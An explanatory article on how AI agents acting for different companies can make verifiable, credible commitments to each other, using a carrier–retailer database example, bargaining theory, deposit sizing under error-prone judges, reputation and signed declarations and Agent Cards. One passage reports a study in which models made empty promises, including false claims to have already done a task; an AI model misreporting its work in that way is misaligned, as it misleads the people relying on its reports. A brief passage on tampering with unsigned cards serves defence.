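# Verifiable commitments about future conduct between AI agents

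## What it takes for one agent to bind itself to another

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as tool calls, payments and messages, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. When agents with different principals buy from each other, share data or hand each other work, at least one usually has to rely on what the other will do later. A commitment is a restriction that an agent accepts on its own future conduct and owes to a counterparty, either the other agent or that agent's principal. Two older bodies of work are relevant to when a commitment deserves reliance. Economists have developed the theory of bargaining since the 1950s, and computer scientists studying multi-agent systems have expressed promises between programs in formal notation since the 1990s.

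Take a delivery company, the carrier, whose agent asks a retailer's agent for 24 hours of access to the retailer's order database. In return the carrier's agent signs a declaration of scope, which is a machine-readable statement of what it will do, and will not do, within a stated period. There are six clauses:

1. The agent will read only the shipping tables.
2. It will spend at most 2,000 euros of the retailer's money.
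3. It will file a delivery plan by 18:00.
4. It will pass no customer address to anyone.
5. It will use the data only to plan these deliveries.
6. It will choose routes in the retailer's interest.

The signature gives the retailer's agent evidence of who made the declaration. Whether the carrier's agent will act as declared is a separate matter.

### Why the retailer's agent cannot simply believe it

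The carrier can profit from a breach. It might sell the list of customer addresses to a marketing firm, or choose routes that suit its own depots but may cost the retailer more. Game theorists usually model this kind of temptation with the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the game goes back to an experiment in early 1950, in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

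Suppose the two agents act at the same moment, so neither sees what the other does. The retailer's agent either opens the live database or hands over a stale copy that exposes less. The carrier's agent, which has already booked its vans, either abides by the clauses or sells whatever addresses it gets. The first number in each cell is the retailer's payoff and the second is the carrier's.

| | Carrier's agent keeps the clauses | Carrier's agent sells the addresses |
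|---|---|---|
| Retailer's agent opens the live database | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Retailer's agent hands over a stale copy | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. If the carrier's agent plans honestly from a stale copy, the retailer gets most of its deliveries arranged at little risk, but the carrier has vans in the wrong places, so the retailer's payoff is 5 and the carrier's is 0.

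Against a live database, the carrier gets 5 by selling and 3 by keeping the clauses. Against a stale copy, it gets 1 by selling and 0 by keeping them. Selling is therefore a dominant action, one that leaves the carrier better off whatever the retailer's agent does. By the same arithmetic, the stale copy is dominant for the retailer, so both sides end up with 1 when each could have had 3. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player would gain by changing its own choice alone. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) recounts that John Nash proposed equilibrium as a general solution for games in 1951.

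Letting the agents talk beforehand does not change the payoffs in the table. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not affect anyone's payoff. Cheap talk can help agents that want the same thing, such as two van-dispatching agents deciding which of them takes the north loading bay. In the dilemma, the retailer's agent learns nothing from it, because a carrier's agent that planned to sell the addresses would sign the same six clauses as one that did not.

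The real request is also lopsided because the retailer's agent has to open the database in the morning, while the delivery plan arrives by 18:00, if at all. Suppose each side gets 1 if the retailer's agent refuses access. If it grants access, the carrier's agent can keep the clauses, which gives each side 3, or sell the addresses, which gives the carrier 5 and the retailer 0. A retailer's agent that works this through expects to get 0 if it grants access, so it refuses. This leaves the carrier worse off too, since it gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have received from an honest deal.

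Anything that cut the carrier's gain from selling by more than 2, such as a forfeited deposit, would reverse the result. Enforcement is the general name for whatever prevents a breach or penalizes it. Hobbes, in Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), held that bonds get their strength from fear of the consequences of breaking them, "for nothing is more easily broken then a mans word".

### How giving up options can help

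In the pay-first version, being able to sell the addresses leaves the carrier worse off. Removing that option, visibly and before the retailer's agent decides, raises the carrier's payoff from 1 to 3. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on cases like this. In the later reminiscence *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling traces the idea to reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory, as a graduate student, and later to years of watching foreign-aid negotiations.

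Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost the buyer $22,000 including the forfeit, so the buyer would walk away. A seller who can see the bet therefore has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller knows of it and the buyer cannot get out of it. Schelling points out that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A retailer's agent likewise has reason to ask whether the party entitled to collect a penalty from the carrier would waive it for a fee.

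The house buyer binds himself in order to put pressure on the other side. The carrier's agent needs a friendlier device that Schelling calls a promise, which is necessary whenever a deal leaves someone an incentive to cheat. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Schelling explains that a company nobody can sue cannot borrow or sign contracts, because it has no way to guarantee that it will keep its promises. In a game with the same structure as the table above, he concludes that one enforceable promise is enough if the other party can move first, and that simultaneous moves require two. In the database request, the other party can move first, so only the carrier has to make an enforceable promise.

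When parties cannot make enforceable promises, Schelling suggests splitting the deal into instalments. Two donors who have each agreed to give a million dollars if the other does can alternate small gifts, so that neither ever risks more than one gift. The retailer's agent could likewise share the addresses for one delivery district at a time. But the method seems to suit money better than data, because the carrier's agent keeps the addresses it has already received and can sell them all once it has the last district.

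### Predictions, intentions, threats and authorisations

Several other things look like commitments and do not give a counterparty the same grounds for reliance.

A carrier's agent that writes "the plan will probably be ready by 18:00" has made a prediction. If the plan is late, the agent was mistaken but has not broken a promise. This distinction is harder to draw in software than in conversation. Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, define an agent's messages by the commitments they create. In their language, informing someone that one will do something means the same as promising to do it, though they acknowledge that the difference may matter for handling violations. Singh's retrospective essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, keeps the two apart by distinguishing practical commitments, to bring something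 about, from dialectical ones, in which a speaker commits to a claim that something is true.

An intention is a state of the agent itself, and it can differ from what the agent owes. Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has a commitment to every ticket holder but does not intend to board all of them. It is not necessarily deceiving anyone, since it may have good evidence that at least 20 will not turn up. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) points out that an observer who sees the messages can verify what a sender promised, while checking what the sender intended requires knowledge of its inner workings, which is often impossible to get.

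A threat is a kind of commitment, and it has the same credibility problem as a promise, because an agent often has no incentive to carry out a threat that has failed to deter. Unlike a promise, which must still be performed after it works, a threat is carried out only if it fails. The recipient of a promise can also release the promisor from it, whereas a threat would be useless if its target could cancel it.

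Finally, an authorisation is a permission that a principal gives its own agent. The carrier may allow its agent to spend up to 5,000 euros on any job. That permission gives the retailer no claim, and the carrier can raise the figure without wronging anyone. Clause 2 sets a lower limit, which the carrier's agent has an obligation to the retailer to respect. But an authorisation can serve as a commitment when the counterparty can see it and the principal cannot quickly change it. Schelling describes a buyer whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, which holds the price down about as well as the bet does.

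### The parts of a commitment

Researchers on multi-agent systems have tried to define exactly what one agent owes another. Singh's *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999) writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), meaning that a debtor x owes it to a creditor y that the condition p will come about. The commitment holds within a group G, whose norms apply and which acts as the court of appeal in disputes. Fornara and Colombetti add an explicit triggering condition and time intervals. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) draws on both to write a commitment as ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, meaning that the debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless the release ρ applies.

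Clause 3 fits this form well once someone fills in the details missing from the one-line version. The last two rows are additions to the tuple, and the times and sums are invented.

| Element | Clause 3 |
|---|---|
| Debtor (x) | The carrier's agent |
| Creditor (y) | The retailer's agent |
| Condition (φ) | The retailer's agent has opened the shipping tables by 09:00 |
| Action (α) | File a delivery plan that covers every order in those tables |
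| Release (ρ) | A signed message from the retailer's agent withdrawing the request |
| Time window (δ) | From the opening of the tables until 18:00 the same day |
| Way to check | A time-stamped receipt from the retailer's planning system |
| Consequence of breach | Access ends and the carrier forfeits 500 euros |

In Fornara and Colombetti's scheme, the commitment starts as conditional and becomes active when the tables open. It is then fulfilled if the plan arrives in time and violated otherwise.

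The sources behind the release row disagree about who may cancel a commitment. Singh's 1999 scheme lets the creditor or the group release a debtor, and also lets the debtor cancel, subject to the group's policies. Fornara and Colombetti let only the creditor cancel a commitment already in force. The difference matters to a retailer's agent because a carrier's agent that may cancel at will can escape clause 3 by sending a message at 17:59.

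The time window needs similar care. Fornara and Colombetti distinguish content that must become true at some moment in an interval from content that must stay true throughout it. Clause 3 is the first kind. Filing the plan fulfils it at once, and it is breached only if the deadline passes without a filing. Clause 4 is the second kind. One leaked address violates it immediately, and the carrier's agent has fulfilled it only if the interval ends without a leak. If that interval is the 24 hours of access, the agent can sell the addresses in hour 25 without breaking anything it signed. Clauses 4 and 5 therefore probably need windows much longer than the period of access.

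The formal work touches on the two added rows but settles neither. In Fornara and Colombetti's model, a "notifier" declares whether a commitment's content is true or false. Its verdict is final, but they do not specify how it finds out, and violating a commitment carries no penalty. Singh's essay mentions that eBay might penalise a seller who fails to ship, which places the consequence with the surrounding organisation.

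*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design with more thorough checking. Language-model agents attach a completion criterion to each task they delegate, and the delegating agent verifies evidence against it before releasing the other agent from its commitment. If a commitment is violated, the delegating agent closes it and may look for a replacement. The method beat other ways of coordinating agents by up to 18.7 points in task performance. However, these agents were working as a team on a shared mission, so the result is evidence that explicit commitments help with keeping track of work. It provides little evidence about agents with a reason to cheat, for whom losing one task may matter little.

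A commitment is verifiable when evidence available to the counterparty or an agreed judge can establish a breach, and credible when the counterparty has good reason to expect the agent to keep it. The receipt makes clause 3 verifiable, but the clause is credible only if 500 euros and the loss of access outweigh what the carrier would gain by filing late or not at all. Clause 6 is much harder to verify because it concerns the agent's goal, which no receipt records. Schelling noticed that bargainers who can't observe what they care about often settle for something they can observe, as when a firm pays its salesmen by sales because it cannot measure effort. The retailer might likewise replace clause 6 with a maximum cost per parcel.

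### What is different about AI agents

Human traders who cannot enforce a promise often rely on reputation. According to Schelling, pledging a reputation requires publicity, so that others learn what happened, and continuity, so that present conduct affects later dealings. Continuity is especially hard to secure with AI agents, because an operator can run many copies of an agent, edit it while keeping its name, replace it with another model or shut it down when the job is done. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that instances of the same underlying model can have different users and behave differently, so one instance's good record is weak evidence about the next. They also discuss attacks in which one person creates many fake identities. A carrier that could easily do this would lose little by ruining the reputation of the identity it used to sell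 the addresses.

Nor can the retailer sue the agent, since AI agents are not legal entities. By Schelling's reasoning about the right to be sued, an agent on its own lacks one of the ordinary means of making a promise. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its driver. This would link the debtor named in the table above to the carrier. Building the restraint into the agent is a less reliable substitute. Chan and colleagues observe that if a commitment device works by modifying the agent's weights so that it will take some action, the user can still switch the agent off.

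Software, however, can be inspected in ways that a person can't. An operator can show a counterparty the agent's code, its list of tools and a log of its actions. That evidence alone can show that some promises can't be kept. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty when nothing in the agent's tools or running environment could carry it out, such as a reminder for tomorrow from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. Their checker detects such promises from a single exchange plus the agent's configuration. They tested it on 293 requests for later action. When the models had no tools and no information about their running environment, four small open-weight models gave failing answers 45.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% for a frontier model. Failing answers included false claims to have already done the task. A retailer's agent could check clause 3 in the same way, by finding out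 whether the carrier's agent has a tool for filing plans and will still be running in the late afternoon.

A configuration shows what an agent can do, but it is much weaker evidence of what the agent will choose to do when selling the addresses pays better. Chan and colleagues caution that it may be difficult to give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. Their concern that certified claims go out of date also applies here, because the carrier can edit its agent after the retailer inspects it. An inspection at nine in the morning covers the agent that holds the data at noon only if there is some evidence that the same software is still running.

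## When a commitment is believed: observation, penalties and deposits

Suppose the carrier really has bound its agent, for instance by removing every tool that could send an address outside the company. This restriction helps the carrier only if the retailer's agent can see it, and that agent may see it incorrectly, since an inspection tool can misread a configuration file. A well-known result in game theory suggests that even a small chance of error can do a lot of damage.

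### Commitments seen through noise

The result concerns a game between a leader, who moves first, and a follower. The game simplifies models of competing firms by the economists Stackelberg and Cournot, and each player chooses S or C, named after them. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

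If the two choose at the same moment, C is dominant for the leader, who gets 6 rather than 5 if the follower plays S, and 4 rather than 3 if the follower plays C. The follower's best reply to C is C, so each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the choice, the leader does better with S. The follower then gets 2 from S and only 1 from C, so it plays S and the leader gets 5. A visible commitment to S therefore raises the leader's payoff by 1 and lowers the follower's by 2, which makes it more like the house buyer's bet than the carrier's promise.

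Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, examined how much of this gain remains when the follower's view of the leader's move is slightly unreliable. The payoffs above come from Bagwell's example, which Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through with the game-solving software Gambit. After the leader moves, the follower receives a signal that shows the correct letter 99% of the time and the wrong one 1% of the time. Bagwell found that the leader loses this gain in every pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player randomises.

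Kim's *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals* considers a case where both players expect the leader to play S and the follower to answer with S. If the signal occasionally reads C, the follower, sure that the leader played S, attributes this to noise and still plays S. But if the follower plays S whatever the signal, the leader has no reason to stick to S, because switching to C earns 6 instead of 5. If both players instead expect C, neither has a reason to switch, because the follower ignores a stray S signal and the leader, who can't influence the follower, does best with C. This reasoning doesn't depend on how often the signal is wrong, so one error in a million has the same effect as one in a hundred. A C signal proves that the leader has switched only when errors are impossible.

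The same thing can happen when the retailer's agent inspects the carrier's agent before granting access. If the retailer's agent is certain that the carrier has bound its agent, it will dismiss a worrying result as a glitch and open the database. The carrier could then leave its agent unbound, sell the addresses and get 5.

In reply, van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, pointed out that Bagwell's conclusion depends on setting aside mixed strategies, in which players randomise. When the noise is small, the game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give formulas for the mixed equilibria of a similar game, and these fit Bagwell's payoffs too. At 1% noise there are three equilibria:

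| Equilibrium | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after an S signal | Follower plays S after a C signal | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | never | never | never | 4.00 |
| Mixed, low commitment | 1% | 51% | never | 4.01 |
| Mixed, high commitment | 99% | always | 49% | 4.99 |

In the high-commitment equilibrium, the leader plays C 1% of the time, so the follower can no longer assume that a C signal is an error. It is equally likely that the leader played S and the signal was wrong (0.99 × 0.01) or that the leader played C and the signal was right (0.01 × 0.99). At these odds the follower expects 2.5 from either action, so it is willing to randomise. It answers a C signal with C about half the time, which leaves the leader indifferent between S and C. Turocy's calculations show that this equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the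 time. In the equivalent equilibrium of the database request, the carrier binds its agent about 98% of the time and earns 2.99 instead of 3.

Later work mostly supports the reply. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in generic games, roughly those without coincidental ties in the payoffs, small noise always approximately preserves at least one of the outcomes that occur under perfect observation. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* reconsiders the problem for a leader with private information. According to Kim, the leader's advantage returns if its choice depends on something that only it knows and that doesn't affect the follower's payoff. The follower then can't be sure in advance what the leader will do, so it has reason to heed the signal.

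Huck and Müller also ran an experiment in which economics students played their version of the game for money. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders played S in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Followers mostly believed the signal. Across the noisy sessions, they saw an S signal 212 times and answered with C only 16 times.

So Bagwell's result seems less of a threat in practice than in theory, at least among people. The weakness is still real, because a counterparty can be so confident that evidence no longer changes what it does. A retailer's agent can avoid this by following a fixed rule of granting access only after a clean inspection. Under that rule, the carrier prefers to bind its agent as long as the inspection is wrong less than a third of the time.

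Such a rule is harder to keep if inspections are costly. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard games even a small cost of observing the leader leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the follower could see nothing. A follower that is sure what it will find has no reason to bear that cost. Commitment regains its value when the players are not fully rational, but designers of AI agents might prefer not to rely on that. They could make inspection automatic and nearly costless, so that the follower gains nothing by skipping it.

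### Commitments that depend on each other

Playing S commits the leader to a single action, whatever the follower does. A declaration of scope is usually looser, since it excludes some actions and leaves the rest open. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study leaders who can commit only to a set of actions. If the available sets are intervals that divide up the leader's options without overlapping, the leader's payoff lies between its payoffs under no commitment and full commitment. A carrier's agent that has promised to spend at most 2,000 euros is in roughly this position.

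An unconditional promise can also backfire. In the simultaneous version of the database request, if the carrier's agent bound itself to keep the clauses no matter what, the retailer's agent would hand over the stale copy and leave the carrier with 0. The carrier needs a conditional commitment, one that applies only if the retailer's agent makes a matching one.

Conditional commitments can easily contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma promises to match the other's action, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are consistent with the promises, which don't determine which will occur. The paper's solution is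 to make each commitment respond to the other player's commitment rather than to the resulting action.

One of their examples is a divorce with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse may hire a lawyer, and lawyers know each other's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does. If both hire one, they reach the cooperative outcome in a single round. Two AI agents could do the same by delegating the decision to programs that read each other.

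Kalai and colleagues prove that devices of this kind can, in principle, support almost any deal. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, a single set of commitment devices lets the players reach, as a Nash equilibrium, any pair of payoffs that some joint plan can produce and that gives each player at least its min-max value. A player's min-max value is the payoff it can still secure when the other player does its best to hold it down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between the retailer and the carrier, this is 1 for each side.

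The proof constructs the devices explicitly. Each player submits a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans match, the devices add the numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome from the plan. If one player picks its number uniformly at random, the fractional part is also uniformly random, so the other player cannot change the odds. If the plans differ, both fallback actions take effect. In equilibrium, each player's fallback holds the other to its min-max value, so neither gains by submitting a different plan.

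The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Each device must correctly recognise the other, and neither player can swap or override its device afterwards. Both players know all the payoffs. The devices are voluntary, so each player can still play the original game without committing or revealing its action beforehand. The restriction to two players matters less, since the same technique extends to larger groups if the players who punish a deviation can coordinate. For the carrier and the retailer, the hard parts are recognising the other's device and knowing that it will stay in place. Kalai and colleagues leave open what devices would achieve if players could only partly observe them.

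The theorem also gives no reason to expect a fair deal. The devices can support a payoff of 3 for each side, but they can equally support a coin toss between an honest exchange and one in which the carrier's agent keeps the clauses and receives a stale copy. The coin toss gives the retailer an average of 4 and the carrier 1.5, which is still more than the 1 the carrier gets without a deal. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the parties use cheap talk to choose which contract to sign. Such talk achieves nothing in the dilemma without commitment devices, but it becomes useful when the agents can agree on something binding.

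Real bargainers don't know each other's payoffs, and two extensions address this. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) proves a similar result for players with private information, but only for payoffs that are incentive compatible, meaning that no player would gain by misrepresenting what it knows. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* removes that limit by letting players make their disclosures conditional too. For example, the carrier's agent could choose to reveal its true costs only to a counterparty that has committed to reciprocate.

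### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit is money or another asset that an agent forfeits if a judge finds that it has breached its commitment. Deposits don't require a device that can recognise another device, but judges sometimes miss breaches and sometimes find breaches that didn't occur. The conditions below are derived here from the payoffs of the database request and are not a published result.

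Suppose both agents post a deposit b and get it back unless the judge finds a breach. Let q be the chance that the judge catches a breach, and f the chance that the judge mistakes honest conduct for one. The agents care only about expected payoffs, and a forfeited deposit goes to neither of them. If the retailer's agent opens the live database, the carrier's agent expects 3 − fb from keeping the clauses and 5 − qb from selling the addresses. Keeping them pays if

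3 − fb ≥ 5 − qb, which means b ≥ 2/(q − f).

This requires q to be larger than f. A judge who condemns honest and dishonest agents equally often deters nobody, however large the deposit. *BE-CTDE* (2026), a scheme in which learning agents stake tokens on their good behaviour, derives the same difference between the two rates. A deposit that satisfies the condition also deters an agent from breaching when the other side breaches, because the temptation is then only 1 instead of 2.

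The deposit can't be too large either, because honest agents sometimes lose it. Signing beats mutual defection if

3 − fb ≥ 1, which means b ≤ 2/f.

A deposit can meet both conditions only if 2/(q − f) is no more than 2/f, which simplifies to q ≥ 2f. This means the judge must be at least twice as likely to condemn a guilty agent as an innocent one.

| Chance of catching a breach (q) | Chance of a false finding (f) | Smallest deposit | Largest deposit | Honest agent's payoff at the smallest deposit |
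|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.67 | 40 | 2.87 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 20 | 40 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |

If one unit is worth 1,000 euros, a deposit of about 2,670 euros makes the deal safe when the judge is good. When the judge is poor, it takes a deposit of 20,000 euros to protect a deal worth 3,000 euros to each side, and mistaken findings cost an honest carrier half of what it gains by cooperating. At q = 0.10, mistaken findings cost the carrier the whole gain.

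The required ratio rises with the temptation. If the carrier gained 20 rather than 2 by selling the list instead of keeping the clauses, the judge would have to be eleven times as likely to condemn a guilty agent as an innocent one. With f at 0.05, the judge would have to catch at least 55% of breaches.

A single deposit for the whole declaration is therefore imprecise, because some breaches are much easier to detect than others. Overspending under clause 2 leaves a payment as evidence, so q may be close to 1. A leaked address under clause 4 might never be detected. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets the required penalty at the gain from misreporting divided by the chance of detection, which matches the first condition above when f is zero. As detection becomes very rare, the parties have to improve the contract's checks or accept a risk that no financial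 bond can cover.

Realistic values of q are hard to find. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, has several agents carry out the same task and vote. It assumes that an honest agent using a language model as judge detects manipulation 33% to 67% of the time. At the midpoint of 50%, two independent honest checkers would catch 75% of cases, provided colluding agents don't hold the majority. But if each checker wrongly flags 5% of honest conduct and one flag is enough to condemn, adding the second checker raises f from 5% to nearly 10%. The smallest deposit falls from 4.44 to 3.07, but an honest agent's expected loss rises from 0.22 to 0.30.

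### Who gets a forfeited deposit

The derivation assumed that neither agent receives the forfeited deposit. Paying it to the retailer, as the victim, would let the retailer's agent profit from accusing an honest carrier. With a deposit of 20 and a 5% chance that a false accusation succeeds, each attempt would earn 1 on average. False accusations would also raise f, which would increase the deposit the carrier has to post.

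Destroying the money removes that motive, and some designs destroy part of it. In *BE-CTDE*, a fixed share of each forfeited stake is burned (permanently destroyed), and the agents that nobody flagged split the rest. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes burning a deployer's bond when its agent causes verified harm, and compensating only objectors who can prove the harm affected them. For the database request, this would mean paying the retailer for losses it can prove and giving it none of the remainder.

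Fewer people will look for breaches if nobody earns anything from finding them. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), an accountability scheme for supply chains, divides a forfeited stake between the party that exposed the breach, others who corroborated it and a common treasury, but leaves the exact split open. Monitoring is costly and only the first reporter of a contradiction gets paid, so monitors are likely to do too little of it. If the reward is generous, however, an offender can arrange for a friend to report the breach and pass the reward back. If the reward is half of the deposit, the offender then loses only the other half, and the deposit has to double to have the same effect.

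Requiring accusers to post a deposit as well helps deter false claims. In *Breaking the Secret* (2026), which deals with collusion among robots, an agent that reports others loses its deposit if the system manager rejects the report. The manager accepts the report only if the accused agents later behave as it predicted. If an accepted report earns a reward of 20 and a false one has a 5% chance of being accepted, a deposit of about 1.05 is enough to make false accusations unprofitable. The deposit shouldn't be much higher than necessary, because an honest accuser with incomplete evidence also risks losing it.

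The judge's pay matters for the same reason. *TAO* (2025), a system for checking neural network computations, takes deposits from both the party that submits a result and anyone who challenges it. Committee members who rule on a claim receive the user's fee if they find no fraud and a share of the forfeited deposit if they do. If those two amounts are not similar, members have a financial interest in one of the verdicts.

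### Repeated dealings and reputation

The prospect of future work can deter breaches, as a deposit does. Suppose that after each job there is a chance d of another, and that the retailer's agent grants access until it detects a breach, then refuses it permanently. With perfect detection, a carrier that always keeps the clauses expects a total of 3/(1 − d). One that sells the addresses gets 5 now and 1 on each later occasion, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). The carrier does at least as well by keeping the clauses if d is at least one half.

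Mistakes raise this threshold to 1/(1 + q − 2f). With q = 0.8 and f = 0.05, d has to be at least 0.59, or an average run of about 2.4 jobs. With q = 0.15, it has to be at least 0.95, or about 21 jobs. When q is only 2f, no chance of future work is high enough. The same limit applies to deposits, because the future trade is in effect a deposit that an honest carrier can lose through a false finding.

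Reputation extends the punishment to other retailers' business. If they hear about the breach, the carrier loses their business too, so it has something at stake even if it will never meet the same retailer again. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that reputation mechanisms need accurate monitoring and patient players. AI agents can fail to meet either requirement.

An agent that an operator creates for one job and then deletes has a d of zero. A longer but fixed run of jobs doesn't necessarily help. If both sides know that the tenth job is the last, the carrier's agent has nothing to lose on that job and will sell the addresses, so the retailer's agent will refuse it. The carrier's agent then has nothing to lose on the ninth job either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier job, back to the first.

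A reputation is also worth no more as security than it costs to replace with a new identity. If retailers trust newcomers and registering a new agent costs the carrier the equivalent of 0.1 units, its reputation is worth at most 0.1 units as security. Retailers can respond by distrusting all newcomers, but this harms the honest ones. Even a long record may reveal little if the stakes change, because an agent that plans to sell a large customer database one day has every reason to handle small ones impeccably until then.

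Punishment also requires someone to remember the offence. Schlegel and Sun study agents that can commit to forgetting, for example by running in secure hardware that deletes what they have learned. They see benefits in this because reputation can prolong bargaining. But an agent that credibly forgets past offers can't sustain threats based on reputation. A retailer's agent that starts each morning with an empty memory can't refuse to deal with a carrier because it cheated the day before, unless the retailer keeps the record for the agent.

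Identity binding deals with several of these problems at once, since a company with depots and staff is much harder to replace than a piece of software. The retailer can then accept a smaller deposit from a carrier it expects to deal with again. With the poor judge from before (q = 0.15 and f = 0.05), a carrier that expects no further work has to post a deposit of 20, while one that expects about ten jobs in a row, and would lose the remaining ones if the judge found a breach, has to post only 11.

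## What a signature on a declaration of scope proves

A retailer can accept a smaller deposit from a carrier it expects to meet again, but only if it knows which carrier it is dealing with. A digital signature identifies the carrier and fixes the wording of the six clauses, so the carrier can't substitute a different version later.

### Signing the six clauses

The carrier's agent first writes the declaration as structured text. In the common JSON format, clause 2 might read `{"clause":2,"currency":"EUR","max_spend":2000}`. Another program could write the same fields in a different order without changing the meaning, but the signature check would then fail because a signature covers exact bytes. Both sides therefore put the text into a fixed form before they sign or check it. According to the notes to *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a code library for agent messages, the library uses the RFC 8785 standard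 for this because Rust and Python programs can otherwise order the same fields differently.

The agent then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a text of any length into 256 bits. Changing 2,000 to 20,000 in the text produces an unrelated hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

To sign, the agent combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the carrier should hold. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A miniature version uses powers of 2 and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. These remainders repeat every 11 steps, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. If the private key is 7, the public key is the remainder of 2⁷ = 128, which is 13. The agent picks a fresh random number, say 3, and computes 2³ = 8. It hashes the 8 together with the declaration, which gives,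 say, 4. It then computes 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which is 9 modulo 11. The signature is the pair (8, 9).

The retailer's agent recomputes the hash from the text it received and checks whether 2⁹ and 8 × 13⁴ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 6. They match because 13 is the remainder of 2⁷, so 8 × 13⁴ has the same remainder as 2 to the power 3 + 4 × 7. If someone had altered a clause and the hash had come out as 5 instead of 4, 8 × 13⁵ would have left 9 and the check would have failed.

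With numbers this small, anyone can find the 7 by trial and error. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, follows the same pattern with points on an elliptic curve and numbers of about 256 bits. The best published general method for recovering a private key from its public key takes around 2¹²⁸ steps.

The retailer's agent also has to know that the public key is the carrier's, because an impostor can sign with its own private key and supply the matching public key. The carrier can publish its key at a web address it controls, or a certificate authority, a company that checks identities, can sign a statement that links the key to the carrier. The declaration should also name the retailer and include a unique number. Otherwise someone could reuse an old declaration, and its signature would still be valid.

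The carrier's access and its promise in clause 4 need separate expiry dates, because the promise has to outlast the access. If a thief copies the carrier's signing key, the carrier revokes the key by publishing a notice that it is no longer valid, and the retailer's agent should check for such notices. Revocation is harder to handle than expiry because a carrier that regrets its declaration could claim that a thief signed it. The parties can guard against this by agreeing that a declaration remains binding if an independent service time-stamped it before the notice appeared.

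A declaration that passes these checks is good evidence that someone with access to the carrier's private key signed exactly this text. A judge can repeat the checks without trusting either side. But the declaration would also pass if the carrier's agent had no tool for filing plans, or if the carrier had already found a buyer for the addresses.

### Agent Cards and payment mandates

Agent2Agent (A2A), now at version 1.0, is a Linux Foundation protocol for communication between agents. Each agent publishes a file called an Agent Card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the card states who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. An operator can sign the card using the steps above. The signature includes an identifier for the key and a web address for fetching it. A careful client accepts only addresses it already associates with the operator, because an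 impostor could otherwise direct it to the impostor's own key.

Signing a card is optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that clients should verify a signature when a card has one, but they still need their own policy on which issuers and algorithms to accept and what to do when someone revokes a key. In AG2, a software library for building agents, signing and verification are separate features that developers have to switch on. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that without them, someone could tamper with a card to send the client's requests to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the agent lacks.

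All of this protects a description of the agent. A carrier could probably add the six clauses to its card as an extension, where the signature would cover them, but they would have no more force there than if they were signed elsewhere.

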